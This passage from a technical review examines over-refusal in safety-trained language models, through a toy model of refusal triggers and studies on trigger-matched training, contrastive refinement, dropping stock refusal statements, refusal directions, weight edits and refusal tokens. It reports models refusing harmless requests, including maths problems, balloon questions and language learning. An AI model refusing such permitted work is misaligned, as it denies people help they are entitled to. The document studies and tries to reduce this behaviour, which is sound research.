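A toy model shows what training might do with these four features. Let the chance of refusal be

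P(refusal) = σ(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄ − 3),

where each f is 1 if the prompt has that feature and 0 if it doesn't, each w is a weight that training can change, and σ again turns the total into a probability. While all the weights are zero, the model refuses every prompt about 5% of the time. Training it to refuse the burglary prompt 95% of the time means adding a total of 6 to the weights. All four features occur together at every step, so each weight rises by the same amount, to 1.5. The model then treats other requests like this:

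| Request | Features shared with the burglary prompt | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The burglary prompt itself | 4 | 95% |
| Same novel, same plea, but the user has lost the key to their own flat | 3 | 82% |
| Same plea and lost key, no novel | 2 | 50% |
| Same plea, about a crying baby | 1 | 18% |
| A question about tax | 0 | 5% |

Training on thousands of answered tax questions wouldn't help the tenant who has lost a key, because tax questions contain none of the four features, so the features' weights wouldn't change. Training on the tenant's request, with a helpful answer, would lower the three harmless weights. Training on the tenant's request and the harmful prompt together would put nearly all the weight on the intent to steal.

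Real models don't have a simple list of features. But if they behave even roughly like this, they should refuse harmless prompts less often as those prompts become less like the training prompts. Training on a few harmless examples that closely resemble harmful requests should also prevent more of these refusals than training on many ordinary ones.

### What remains of a harmful prompt

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tests both predictions. It defines a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training prompt after the cues that directly indicate harmful intent are removed. To find the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each prompt, then rewrite the prompt to keep those events and remove the harm. They checked that GPT-4o would answer the new version and tried again if it wouldn't. For example, a request for help with breaking into an office filing cabinet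 to steal documents became a request about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally and securely.

GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three distances from the original. Level 1 changes the wording but keeps every object and action. Level 2 may drop one object or action, and Level 3 may drop any number. The Level 3 example leaves out the filing cabinet and is simply about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

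The researchers trained an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B, which had few refusals left, on harmful prompts paired with refusals. With a weight α of 1 on this harmful data, the model trains on nothing else, and with α = 0.2 harmless examples get most of the weight. These are the shares of prompts that the model refused:

| Harmless test prompts | Before training | After, α = 0.2 | After, α = 1 |
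|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

As the explanation predicts, with α = 0.2 the model refuses less often as the wording moves away from the training prompts. With α = 1, refusals hardly fall because the model refuses almost everything.

The rows differ in how suspicious the requests sound as well as in their distance from the training data. A request to get into a filing cabinet sounds a little suspicious even with the word "legally" in it, more so than a vaguer request for documents. Llama 2, which already had safety training, refused 22.2% of the triggers and only 3.2% of the Level 3 versions before the experiment began. The uncensored model is better evidence because it refused almost none of either at the start, but the training could also have made it more likely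 to refuse anything faintly suspicious.

In a separate check, the researchers compared Llama 2's activations on everyday questions from a test set called Koala with its activations on the triggers. The questions it refused were closer to the triggers than the questions it answered.

### Training the model to answer the triggers

The remedy is to pair the triggers with helpful answers and use them as the harmless part of the training data. The researchers compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public collection. These are their results for the uncensored Llama-3-8B:

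| Test | Before training | With everyday instructions | With answered triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Look-alikes refused (OR-Bench, hard subset) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The 248 matched examples prevented far more mistaken refusals than the everyday instructions, but also let through more harmful requests. They worked best on maths and database questions. The model still refused more than half of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The researchers write that their method brings refusals below the level before training, but in this comparison refusals did not fall below that level on any of the five harmless test sets, for either Llama or a similar version of Qwen2.5-7B.

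The comparison probably overstates the remedy's benefit. Refusing 96% of school maths problems after training that included 22,000 ordinary examples isn't typical of this recipe, since the models that Bianchi and colleagues trained on a similar mix still handled everyday requests well. Both error rates also rely on phrase matching, which misses refusals worded differently.

Refusals depend heavily on how closely the harmless training data matches the original triggers. Replacing those triggers with Level 2 rewordings, which drop a single detail, raised refusals of everyday questions from 21.1% to 54.6%, almost as high as when the harmless data was everyday instructions. The share of harmful requests that got past the model fell from 8.0% to 3.5%.

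López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested closely matched data on a narrower problem, getting Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. After training on refusals, the model refused 74% of safe XSTest questions, up from 2%. They then turned each harmful training prompt into a pair, with a harmful paraphrase to refuse and a harmless request on the same subject to answer.

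On 1,539 new pairs of harmless and harmful prompts, refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16% when the training included paired data. Refusals of the harmful prompts also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. If harmless and harmful requests are equally common, the model makes about seven fewer mistaken refusals for each harmful request it stops refusing. Harmless requests are much more common in real traffic, so the ratio would be higher there. But the new pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs, and people may phrase both kinds of request differently.

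The source of the helpful answers also affected refusals. In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from an outside dataset with Qwen's own answers, and refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. Gupta and colleagues also trained on the model's own answers, which may partly explain why their contrast data, mixed 1:1 with attack prompts, removed more than half of the extra refusals.

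### Measuring how far a refusal spreads

The locksmith example assumes that prompts share features. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measure the sharing inside the model. Let J(x) be a table with a row for each word that could start the answer to prompt x and a column for each of the model's weights. Each entry gives how much that word's score changes when that weight changes slightly. For two prompts x′ and x, the researchers calculate

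K(x′, x) = J(x′) J(x)ᵀ, and similarity(x′, x) = ‖K(x′, x)‖ / ‖K(x′, x′)‖,

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the answers to both prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, K is large, and a training step on x also moves the answer to x′. If they depend on different weights, K is close to zero and the step on x leaves x′ alone. Dividing by K(x′, x′) compares this with the effect of training on x′ directly.

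In the toy model, K counts shared features. The tenant's request has three features, all shared with the burglary prompt, so the similarity is 3/3, or 1. A training step on the burglary prompt therefore moves the tenant's answer as much as an equally strong step on the tenant's own request. If the request about the crying baby has two features besides the plea, its similarity is 1/3.

The full table is far too big to compute for a model with billions of weights, so Lu and colleagues used only a subset of the weights and the highest-scoring candidates for the first word of the answer, which largely settles whether the model refuses. They applied the measure to 25 toxic prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. Similarity between the toxic prompts and the look-alikes was high before safety training and stayed high throughout, so the training never taught the model to separate them. The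 measure has no sign, so it shows how strongly one prompt affects another but not whether refusals rise or fall. The evidence on direction is the probability of a refusal during training, which rose and fell together for toxic prompts and look-alikes.

### Separating the prompts before safety training

Lu and colleagues respond by adding a short stage before safety training, which they call Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR):

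1. Collect 250 look-alikes from XSTest and 500 toxic prompts from a public dataset. Neither set needs answers.
2. Train the model so that its activations at a middle layer are alike for two prompts from the same set and unlike for two prompts from different sets. Pairs that the model confuses most get the largest corrections, and the later layers stay frozen.
3. Run ordinary safety training with 20,000 everyday instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals.

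The extra stage took less than a minute for each model, compared with 18 to 24 minutes for the safety training. These are the results with and without it:

| Model | Look-alikes refused, without DCR | Look-alikes refused, with DCR | Unsafe answers, without DCR | Unsafe answers, with DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 17% | 28% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 29% | 5% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 15% | 7% | 9% |

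The look-alikes here are OR-Bench's hard subset. DCR did even better on XSTest, but it used XSTest's safe questions as training data, so its gains on four other test sets, including OR-Bench, are more informative. On the smallest model, these gains also held up when the answers were judged by GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 instead of by matching them against a list of refusal phrases.

The stage also reduced helpfulness. For the two larger models, an automatic judge preferred the DCR model's answers to those of the model trained without the stage in only about 46% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Llama-3-8B's score on OpenBookQA, a test of basic science knowledge, fell from 45% to 39%. Longer training reduced helpfulness further. The smallest model's answers won 51.8% of comparisons after three passes through the contrastive data, but 44.3% after five.

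Lu and colleagues also report that three passes gave the fewest refusals on all five look-alike tests, but in their own figures five passes gave the fewest on four of them. On the fifth, OR-Bench, they give a compliance rate of 93% for three passes in this comparison and 83% for the same setting in their main results. If the 83% is right, five passes gave the fewest refusals on every test, and helpfulness is the only reason to stop at three.

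The theoretical argument is weaker than the measurements. Lu and colleagues try to prove that pushing activations apart lowers an upper bound on K, so that refusals have to spread less. But one step assumes that the product of two vectors' lengths is no larger than their inner product, which is the reverse of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The similarity between toxic prompts and look-alikes did fall substantially in their 25-prompt samples, so the method may well work for the reason they give, but the proof doesn't establish this.

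### Removing the refusal from the safe answer

Unlike these remedies, which all work on the prompts, *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) changes only the answers. Most safe answers in training data combine a stock refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") with a reason (it's illegal, or someone could get hurt). In the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues, 1,922 of 2,163 responses have this form.

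Kim and Kim took 256 of these examples and made versions with the statement only, the reason only, and both. They added each version to 1,024 everyday instructions and trained four models with no earlier instruction training. The model trained on full answers declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained on reasons alone gave instructions.

| Model | Safe XSTest questions refused, statement and reason | Same, reason only | Harmful requests answered, statement and reason | Same, reason only |
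|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 29% | 2% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 51% | 25% | 0% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 32% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 35% | 2% | 3% |

Dropping the statement roughly halved mistaken refusals in all four models. The refusal rates look high partly because Kim and Kim's judge counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal. Their judge agreed with human readers more closely than a standard classifier did.

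The harmful requests in the table come from MaliciousInstruct, the test where dropping the statement reduced safety most. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, Llama answered 2% of them and Mistral none after training on reasons alone. On four tests that include jailbreak-style prompts, the average rate of harmful answers was lower with reasons alone, by a percentage point or less for each model. If dropping the statement reduces safety, it does so by a few points at most, on plain harmful requests.

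Several variations help to explain the effect:

- Moving the statement from the start of the answer to the end cut Llama's refusals on XSTest from 61% to 40%.
- Cutting the reason to one sentence, about as long as a bare refusal statement, kept nearly all of the benefit, so length isn't the explanation.
- Reasons that named the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, led to fewer mistaken refusals than reasons that mentioned only "this kind of behaviour" (20% compared with 34% for Llama). They also let through slightly more harmful requests.
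- Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason raised Llama's refusals from 29% to 56%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing.

The last result suggests that the fixed opening causes the problem more than its meaning does. If every safety example begins with the same words and no ordinary example does, the model can learn to produce those words in response to crude cues in the prompt. After training with refusal statements, the first word of Llama's answer to a harmful prompt was almost entirely predictable. After training on reasons alone, it was much less predictable, and the model had to take more of the prompt into account. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one cut Llama's refusals to 45% but did not reduce Gemma's on the same test.

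Adding more safety data can also increase refusals of harmless requests. When Kim and Kim increased it from 256 to 2,048 examples, Llama's XSTest refusals rose from 52% to 84% with refusal statements alone, but stayed at about 30% with reasons alone. Qwen's refusals rose by 11 points under both. A developer who has to add a lot of hardening data for one category may therefore have more to gain from replacing bare refusals with reasons, though the Qwen result shows that this doesn't always keep refusals from rising.

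### Attaching refusals to a single word

Kim and Kim also tested directly whether a refusal statement can attach itself to a word. They chose five words that appear in both harmful and harmless prompts: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. All 256 harmful training prompts got answers with reasons, and in each of five training runs only the roughly 51 prompts containing one chosen word also got a refusal statement. The researchers then asked each model 50 harmless questions for each word. These are the shares that Llama answered:

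| Word in the harmless questions | No statements in training | Statements attached to this word | Statements attached to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

For four of the words, compliance fell by more than one question out of 50 only when the statements were paired with that word, though the drop for "kill" was just three questions. The exception was money, where Llama answered only 42% of the questions whichever other word the statements were paired with.

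The pattern also held in the other three models, though less cleanly. In all 20 combinations of model and word, compliance was lowest, or tied for lowest, when the statements went with that word. But Gemma and Qwen often answered fewer questions about the other words too. Gemma answered 60% of the money questions when trained without the statements, and between 32% and 40% in every run that included them. Kim and Kim describe compliance for the other words as largely unchanged, which fits Llama better than Gemma. Part of the effect is specific to a word, and part is a general increase in caution.

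This experiment is the closest of the three to a causal test, because the prompts and reasons were identical in every run and only the placement of the statement changed. It also suggests how the vocabulary effect Campbell saw among security teams could arise, though nobody knows what training data those models had.

### Comparing the three remedies

All the figures below are for models from the Llama 3 family with 8 billion weights, before and after each remedy:

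| Remedy | What it needs | Look-alikes refused | Harmful requests answered | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the triggers (*Deactivating Refusal Triggers*) | A harmless rewrite of each harmful training prompt, with a helpful answer | 99.9% to 59.2% (OR-Bench) | 1.4% to 8.0% (SORRY-Bench) | 8 billion weights |
| DCR (Lu and colleagues) | Two sorted sets of prompts and the ability to train on the model's activations | 41% to 15% (OR-Bench) | 7% to 9% (five test sets) | 8 billion weights |
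| Dropping the statement (Kim and Kim) | Rewritten answers to the harmful prompts | 61% to 29% (XSTest) | 2% to 6% (MaliciousInstruct) | 72 billion weights |

Each remedy mainly reduces mistaken refusals and gives up a little safety, but they can't be ranked by the size of that reduction. On the same OR-Bench prompts, Lu and colleagues' untreated Llama refused 41%, while the trigger-trained Llama still refused 59.2% after treatment. Differences in the starting model and in how heavily each team trained it probably affect these rates more than the remedy does.

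The results also seem to conflict on how much it helps to add look-alikes to the safety data. It made a large difference in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* and for López-Ávila and colleagues. When Lu and colleagues compared it with DCR, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's OR-Bench refusals from 66% to 47% but left Llama's at 41%. But they added only 250 look-alikes to 21,000 other examples and took them from a different source than the toxic prompts, so the match was poor. That fits the finding that even slightly mismatched examples do little good. However, DCR used the same 250 look-alikes and did much better, so a close match can't be essential to every method.

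Accounts of the cause also differ. Kim and Kim halved the refusals by changing only the answers, which suggests that harmless features of the prompts aren't the whole explanation. The two accounts are compatible if a feature becomes a trigger more easily when the model can link it to a short, uniform response. A refusal statement is such a response from its first word, which is where Lu and colleagues measured the spread.

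Dropping the refusal statement looks like the easiest remedy to try, since it needs no new prompts, and the evidence for it covers the most models. It cut refusals on XSTest from 50% to 25% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 58% to 21% for Qwen2.5-72B. Developers who adopt it also have to change their tests, because phrase matching would count an answer that explains why a request is dangerous without saying "I can't" as a successful attack. Training the model to answer harmless prompts that contain the triggers takes more work, but it suits hardening in one category most directly. For a model trained to refuse malware requests, the triggers would include the code, logs and vocabulary that defenders also use.

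Kim and Kim, like Lu and colleagues, started from models without safety training, whereas a developer repairing a deployed model that refuses too much has to remove associations it has already learned. The nearest test of such a repair is the Llama 2 run in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. After further safety training with answered triggers, Llama 2's refusals fell from 56% to 39% on one benchmark of harmless prompts but rose from 4.9% to 55.3% on OR-Bench's hard subset. The rise may be overstated, because 4.9% is oddly low for a model family that refused at least 14% of XSTest's easier questions. For a model that already refuses too much, changing what it is rewarded for may work better.

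## Whether the change stays inside the chosen category

Hardening a model against one category of harm can also change how often it refuses requests in others. This is useful when those requests are harmful, but not when they are harmless. For example, a model trained to refuse malware requests becomes safer if it also stops helping with fraud, but less useful if it starts refusing questions about tax returns.

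Training a model to refuse one kind of request can make it refuse more of the other requests it should decline, but also more of those it should answer. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama-3-8B on everyday instructions plus up to 2,000 refusals of a single kind: questions that were vague about dates or concerned events after the model's training data ended. The refusal rate on other requests the model should decline, such as incomplete ones, rose from about 40% to about 50%. On TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions, it rose from about zero to about 15%. Even 200 refusals were enough to raise both rates. Adding one similar but answerable question for every refusal kept both rates close to where they started, which prevented the unwanted refusals but also lost the improvement on requests the model should decline.

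Training on refusals alone can do far more damage. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compared this approach with their own method on six open models from Meta and Google, across five categories (crime, hate, health, legal and sexual). Each run trained a model on about 700 prompts from one category, all paired with refusals. The models then refused 93–100% of new prompts from that category, but they also refused 18.6–99.2% of ordinary harmless requests, up from at most 1.4%.

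### Directions in a model's activations

These results could mean that a model has one general tendency to refuse, so any training that strengthens it does so for every subject. Or the model could have separate tendencies for different subjects, which carelessly chosen training data strengthens together. Researchers have tried to distinguish these two explanations by looking at directions in the model's activations.

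At each word of a prompt, every layer of the model produces a list of activations. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the list has 3,584 numbers. Each list is a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions, and the difference between two points is a direction. Yu and colleagues used one such direction, the refusal feature, in adversarial training. It is the average activations on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Limiting the first average to prompts that call for one kind of refusal gives a direction d for that kind.

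The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction d to the model's activations as it runs. Steering with a refusal direction makes the model more likely to refuse.

Suppose a model had only two activations, with averages of (2, 1) on harmless prompts, (6, 1) on hate speech and (4, 4) on requests for medical advice. Subtracting the harmless average gives a hate direction of (4, 0) and a medical direction of (2, 3), with a cosine similarity of about 0.55. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever its two activations add up to more than 6. Adding either direction to an average harmless prompt raises the total from 3 to 7 or 8, so the model refuses. Two quite different directions can therefore have the same effect on refusal.

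### Eleven kinds of refusal with one trade-off

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports something like this in real models. The researchers studied eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, help with crime and professional advice, but also of incomplete questions, tasks the model can't perform and requests that treat it as a person. For each kind, they calculated a direction in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat from 32 prompts of that kind and 32 harmless ones.

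In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

The researchers then steered each model along each direction on the same 200 prompts. Half of the prompts called for a refusal and half were harmless, and within each half they had picked equal numbers that the model got right and wrong. Before steering, every model therefore refused exactly 50% of both. These are some of the results, as the percentage of prompts to refuse that the model refused, followed by the percentage of harmless ones:

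| Direction used | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Professional advice | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Tasks the model can't perform | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Incomplete questions | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

Whenever steering raised one rate, it raised the other by about as much. Across all 33 combinations of model and direction, the model handled between 47.5% and 53.5% of prompts correctly.

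At these strengths most of the models refuse nearly everything, so the table can't show whether some directions do better with weaker steering. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and report much the same trade-off, though refusals unrelated to safety rose a little more gradually. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights and make no claim about much larger ones.

Steering adds the same numbers to the activations for every prompt, so it can move the model's refusal boundary but can't teach the model to tell prompts apart. Kasliwal and colleagues compared this kind of steering with a version that acts only when a separate check finds that the prompt resembles the target category. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B refused 42.2% of crime prompts and 1.2% of ordinary requests. Steering every prompt raised these rates to 84.6% and 25.0%, while steering only the flagged prompts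 gave 81.8% and 1.8%. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the check failed and both versions refused 48.6% of ordinary requests, so keeping a change inside its category depends mainly on recognising the category.

The eleven directions do differ in how they make the model refuse. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, and the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. Directions from SORRY-Bench's categories led to moral judgements or professional disclaimers. Joad and colleagues looked for the reason with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. They found a small core of features common to all kinds of refusal and many others specific to one or a few kinds.

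### Signals that belong to one category

If each category also has a signal of its own, a developer might be able to strengthen that signal and leave the rest alone. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* examines what such signals do. The researchers used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and eleven harm categories, with 100 pairs of closely matched harmful and harmless prompts for each. They calculated a harm direction v for each category and a general one from pairs drawn from all the categories. With g as the general direction scaled to length 1, the part of v that belongs to the category alone is

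v − (v · g) g,

which is at right angles to the general direction.

The effect of adding this remainder to the activations on 100 harmless prompts varied by category. The signals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made all three models much more likely to say that a harmless request could cause harm, while several other signals had almost no effect. The categories ranked similarly across models on this measure, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. The models agreed less on how the signals affected refusals, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80.

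The signals also affected harm judgements and refusals differently. In Qwen, the hate signal raised the share of harmless requests that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made it refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The signal for illegal activity raised harm judgements by only 5.1 points, but made the model refuse 7.1% of harmless requests. A developer who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the hate signal's effect on harm judgements.

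In the result most relevant to spill-over, the researchers added a category's signal at one layer, and the activations in later layers usually moved towards the general harm direction. They moved by more than they did with five random directions that, like the category's signal, were at right angles to the general harm direction. A push specific to one category can therefore become a general one before the model answers. The tests of behaviour compared steering only with the unsteered model, not with random directions, so part of those effects could come from disturbing the activations in any direction. The results held up on another 100 prompts.

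Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested in Gemma-2-9B whether a signal from one kind of refusal changes the wording of another. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model's own hidden instructions. The model's internal directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.25. When they added the harmful-request direction on ten questions about hidden instructions, the model still mostly refused, but terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions of the same strength. The reverse test had a much smaller effect.

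They also strengthened features linked to each direction on 50 ordinary questions. The model refused 8 of them with the harmful-request features and 7 with the others, while random features caused no refusals in 150 attempts. In one refusal it called learning a language "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". These samples are very small. The list of counted phrases also includes "I cannot provide", so part of the rise in those phrases may just reflect a more formulaic style of refusal. Still, the results suggest that a strange reason for refusing is a sign of spill-over from another category.

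### Editing a small part of the weights for one category

Steering has to run every time the model answers. Kasliwal and colleagues instead built the change into the model's weights and tried to limit it to the ones that matter for refusing in one category:

1. They measured which parts of the model's layers have most influence on whether an answer to prompts from the category starts like a refusal.
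2. They kept the top 15% or 20% of these parts, which make up less than 5% of all the weights.
3. They calculated a change Δθ to those weights that makes refusals more likely, leaving all the others fixed.
4. They added it to the original weights θ at a strength α, so that the new model is θ + αΔθ.

They chose α for each model and category so that the model refused as many target prompts as possible while refusing less than 10% of ordinary requests, or 15% for health and legal. The low rates for ordinary requests are therefore partly a result of this rule. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, as percentages:

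| Category edited | Target prompts refused before | After | Ordinary requests refused | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.2 | 63.1 | 73.9 |
| Crime | 42.2 | 83.6 | 2.6 | 64.1 | 73.0 |
| Hate | 61.8 | 83.6 | 1.0 | 63.2 | 74.3 |
| Health | 12.2 | 51.4 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 68.9 |
| Legal | 4.4 | 42.6 | 6.2 | 63.5 | 68.9 |
| Sexual | 8.4 | 63.8 | 7.2 | 62.3 | 65.4 |

Training on refusals alone made the same model refuse at least 92% of ordinary requests in every category. The edits did far better, but after the health edit the model still refused about one ordinary request in nine. MMLU scores barely moved, and the model lost at most 1.2 points on school maths problems. It lost more on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, with the largest drop, 8.5 points, after the edit for sexual content. Some of that loss could be refusals counted as wrong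 answers, but Kasliwal and colleagues don't report a breakdown.

Some of the "harmful" prompts behind the health and legal rows look harmless. The health examples include "Write three words on feeling unwell today", and the legal examples include a request for three terms that define a court verdict. A model that refuses half of such prompts has probably become worse. Training it to refuse them may also explain why the health edit raised refusals of ordinary requests the most.

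Choosing which weights to edit helped in only some categories. Kasliwal and colleagues also edited the same type of weights without the selection step. On crime, the unselected edit refused almost the same share of target prompts (86.0%) but 15.4% of ordinary requests, compared with 2.6% for the selected edit. On sexual prompts, the unselected edit did better, refusing the same share of target prompts and 3.8% of ordinary requests rather than 7.2%. Each result comes from one random seed.

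### Reading the cross-category results

Kasliwal and colleagues then tested every edited model on SORRY-Bench, sorted into groups that roughly match the five categories. These are the refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B, with the approximate number of prompts worked out from the percentages:

| Prompts tested | Original model | Crime edit | Hate edit | Health edit | Legal edit | Sexual edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
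| Crime (180) | 88.3 | 98.3 | 95.6 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Hate (80) | 76.2 | 95.0 | 86.2 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Health (40) | 77.5 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| Legal (20) | 65.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sexual (40) | 67.5 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| All 440 prompts | 75.0 | 95.2 | 88.4 | 95.2 | 95.9 | 96.4 |

The original model refused 67.5% of sexual prompts. The sexual edit raised this to 97.5%, but so did the crime and legal edits, and the other two edits came close.

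In the column for the crime edit, refusals rose by 10 points on crime, 19 on hate, 15 on health, 35 on legal and 30 on sexual prompts. The rise on crime is the smallest partly because the original model already refused most of those prompts. The edit added about 89 refusals over the whole benchmark, and only 18 of them were in the crime group.

The edits did not stay inside their categories. Across this table and the equivalent one for Gemma-3-4B, the edit for the matching category had the highest refusal rate in only two of the ten groups and tied for highest in another two. On hate prompts, the hate edit had a smaller effect than any other edit in both models. On Gemma-3-4B, the crime edit raised refusals of legal prompts from 30% to 95%, while the legal edit raised them only to 75%.

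Some of these groups are loosely defined. The sexual group, for instance, also includes political topics and disability. A narrower sexual group gives the same pattern, but the narrowest health group has only ten prompts, too few to show much.

Kasliwal and colleagues explain the transfer by the overlap between the weights they selected for each category. For each pair of categories in Llama-3.1-8B, they divided the number of parts selected for both by the number selected for at least one. The average was 0.571, so two selections share about 73% of their parts on average, while two random selections of 20% would share about 20%. This supports the idea of a common core of refusal, which Joad and colleagues also found. But Kasliwal and colleagues selected parts that separate refusal phrases from compliant ones, and they used the same stock phrases for every category, which probably favours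 whatever the categories have in common.

SORRY-Bench contains only prompts that its developers consider unsafe, so every extra refusal in the table counts as a safety gain. A developer who wants a stricter model overall could welcome the spill-over. Testing harmless prompts that resemble the unsafe ones in the same groups would show how far the spill-over extends to safe requests, but Kasliwal and colleagues didn't do this. Their harmless test set consists of ordinary instructions, such as asking for three adjectives to describe a day, so a model could pass that test and still refuse questions about criminal law or sexual health.

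### A separate control for each kind of refusal

Jain and colleagues tried to build separate controls into the model using refusal tokens. They added special tokens to the training data so that every answer began with a token marking it as an ordinary response or a refusal. One version had a separate refusal token for each of five kinds of request: questions that treat the model as a person, indeterminate questions, incomplete questions, unsafe questions, and tasks the model can't perform.

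After training, the model starts each answer by giving every token a probability. The developer can set a threshold T for each kind of refusal and have the model refuse if

P(token for that kind | prompt) > T.

Suppose the model gives 75% to the ordinary response, 15% to "unsafe" and smaller probabilities to the others. Normally it would most likely answer. It refuses if the threshold for unsafe requests is 0.1 and answers if the threshold is 0.2. The developer can change the threshold without retraining the model, and can use the probability of "unsafe" as a rough measure of how close each request came to a refusal.

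Jain and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 10,000 refusals, with or without about 1,000 examples of contrast data, and tested it on 1,000 requests that it should decline and 379 look-alikes that it should answer. These are the results without any adjustment of thresholds:

| Refusals in training | Tokens | Unsafe requests refused | Indeterminate questions refused | Look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
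| Without contrast data | None | 99.2% | 77.7% | 31.8% |
| Without contrast data | One for all refusals | 99.5% | 84.4% | 32.9% |
| With contrast data | None | 99.2% | 80.4% | 18.2% |
| With contrast data | One for all refusals | 99.5% | 85.8% | 13.3% |
| With contrast data | One for each kind | 99.2% | 85.6% | 11.6% |

Contrast data cut refusals of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones by more than 40%, even at one contrast example for every ten refusals. The token didn't reduce these refusals without contrast data, but with it the tokens reduced them further. Neither addition made much difference to unsafe requests, which the model nearly always refused.

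When Jain and colleagues used separate tokens and lowered the thresholds for two kinds of refusal to 0.1, refusals of indeterminate questions rose from 85.6% to 93.6%. Refusals of questions that treat the model as a person rose from 85.2% to 90.1%, while refusals of look-alikes rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%, a difference of one question. Lowering the single token's threshold to 0.1 raised every kind of refusal, including refusals of look-alikes, which rose from 13.3% to 22.8%. The separate tokens weren't completely independent, since lowering the two thresholds also raised refusals of tasks the model can't perform by about 4 points. Questions that treat the model as a person were the hardest to control separately because many of them also fit another kind. For example, a request for a stock tip could be unsafe, or impossible without current prices.

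These thresholds would probably perform slightly worse on new questions, because Jain and colleagues chose them using the test questions. The token also doesn't fully determine the answer. In one test, the model answered 29 of the 1,048 requests for which it had produced the refusal token, and refused 46 of the 323 for which it had produced the response token.

The main limitation for hardening is that all unsafe requests shared one token. The experiment therefore showed separate control over unsafe and incomplete requests, but not over categories that are more alike, such as cybercrime and biological weapons. According to Khindkar and Povarova, Alagharu and colleagues (2026) later found that training with a token for each kind of refusal gives the model separable directions, which they used to control refusals in several categories. If that holds for harm categories too, the common trade-off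 that Joad and colleagues measured may result from how developers usually train models, and different training could change it.

### Checks that would reveal spill-over

The baseline tests on other categories catch a rise in refusals, but they don't show whether the hardening was specific to its target. A few additions would help:

- **Harden a second copy of the model on a different category**, with the same amount of data, and test both on the target. On crime prompts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 98.3% after the crime edit and 98.9% after the legal one. A developer who looked only at the crime edit would have credited its crime data with the improvement.
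- **Fill in the cross-category table twice**, once with harmful prompts and once with look-alikes from the same groups. A rise in the first table alone is a gain, while a similar rise in both means that the model has become more cautious in general. Khindkar and Povarova also recommend reporting safety results by category, because strong results in one can hide weak ones in another.
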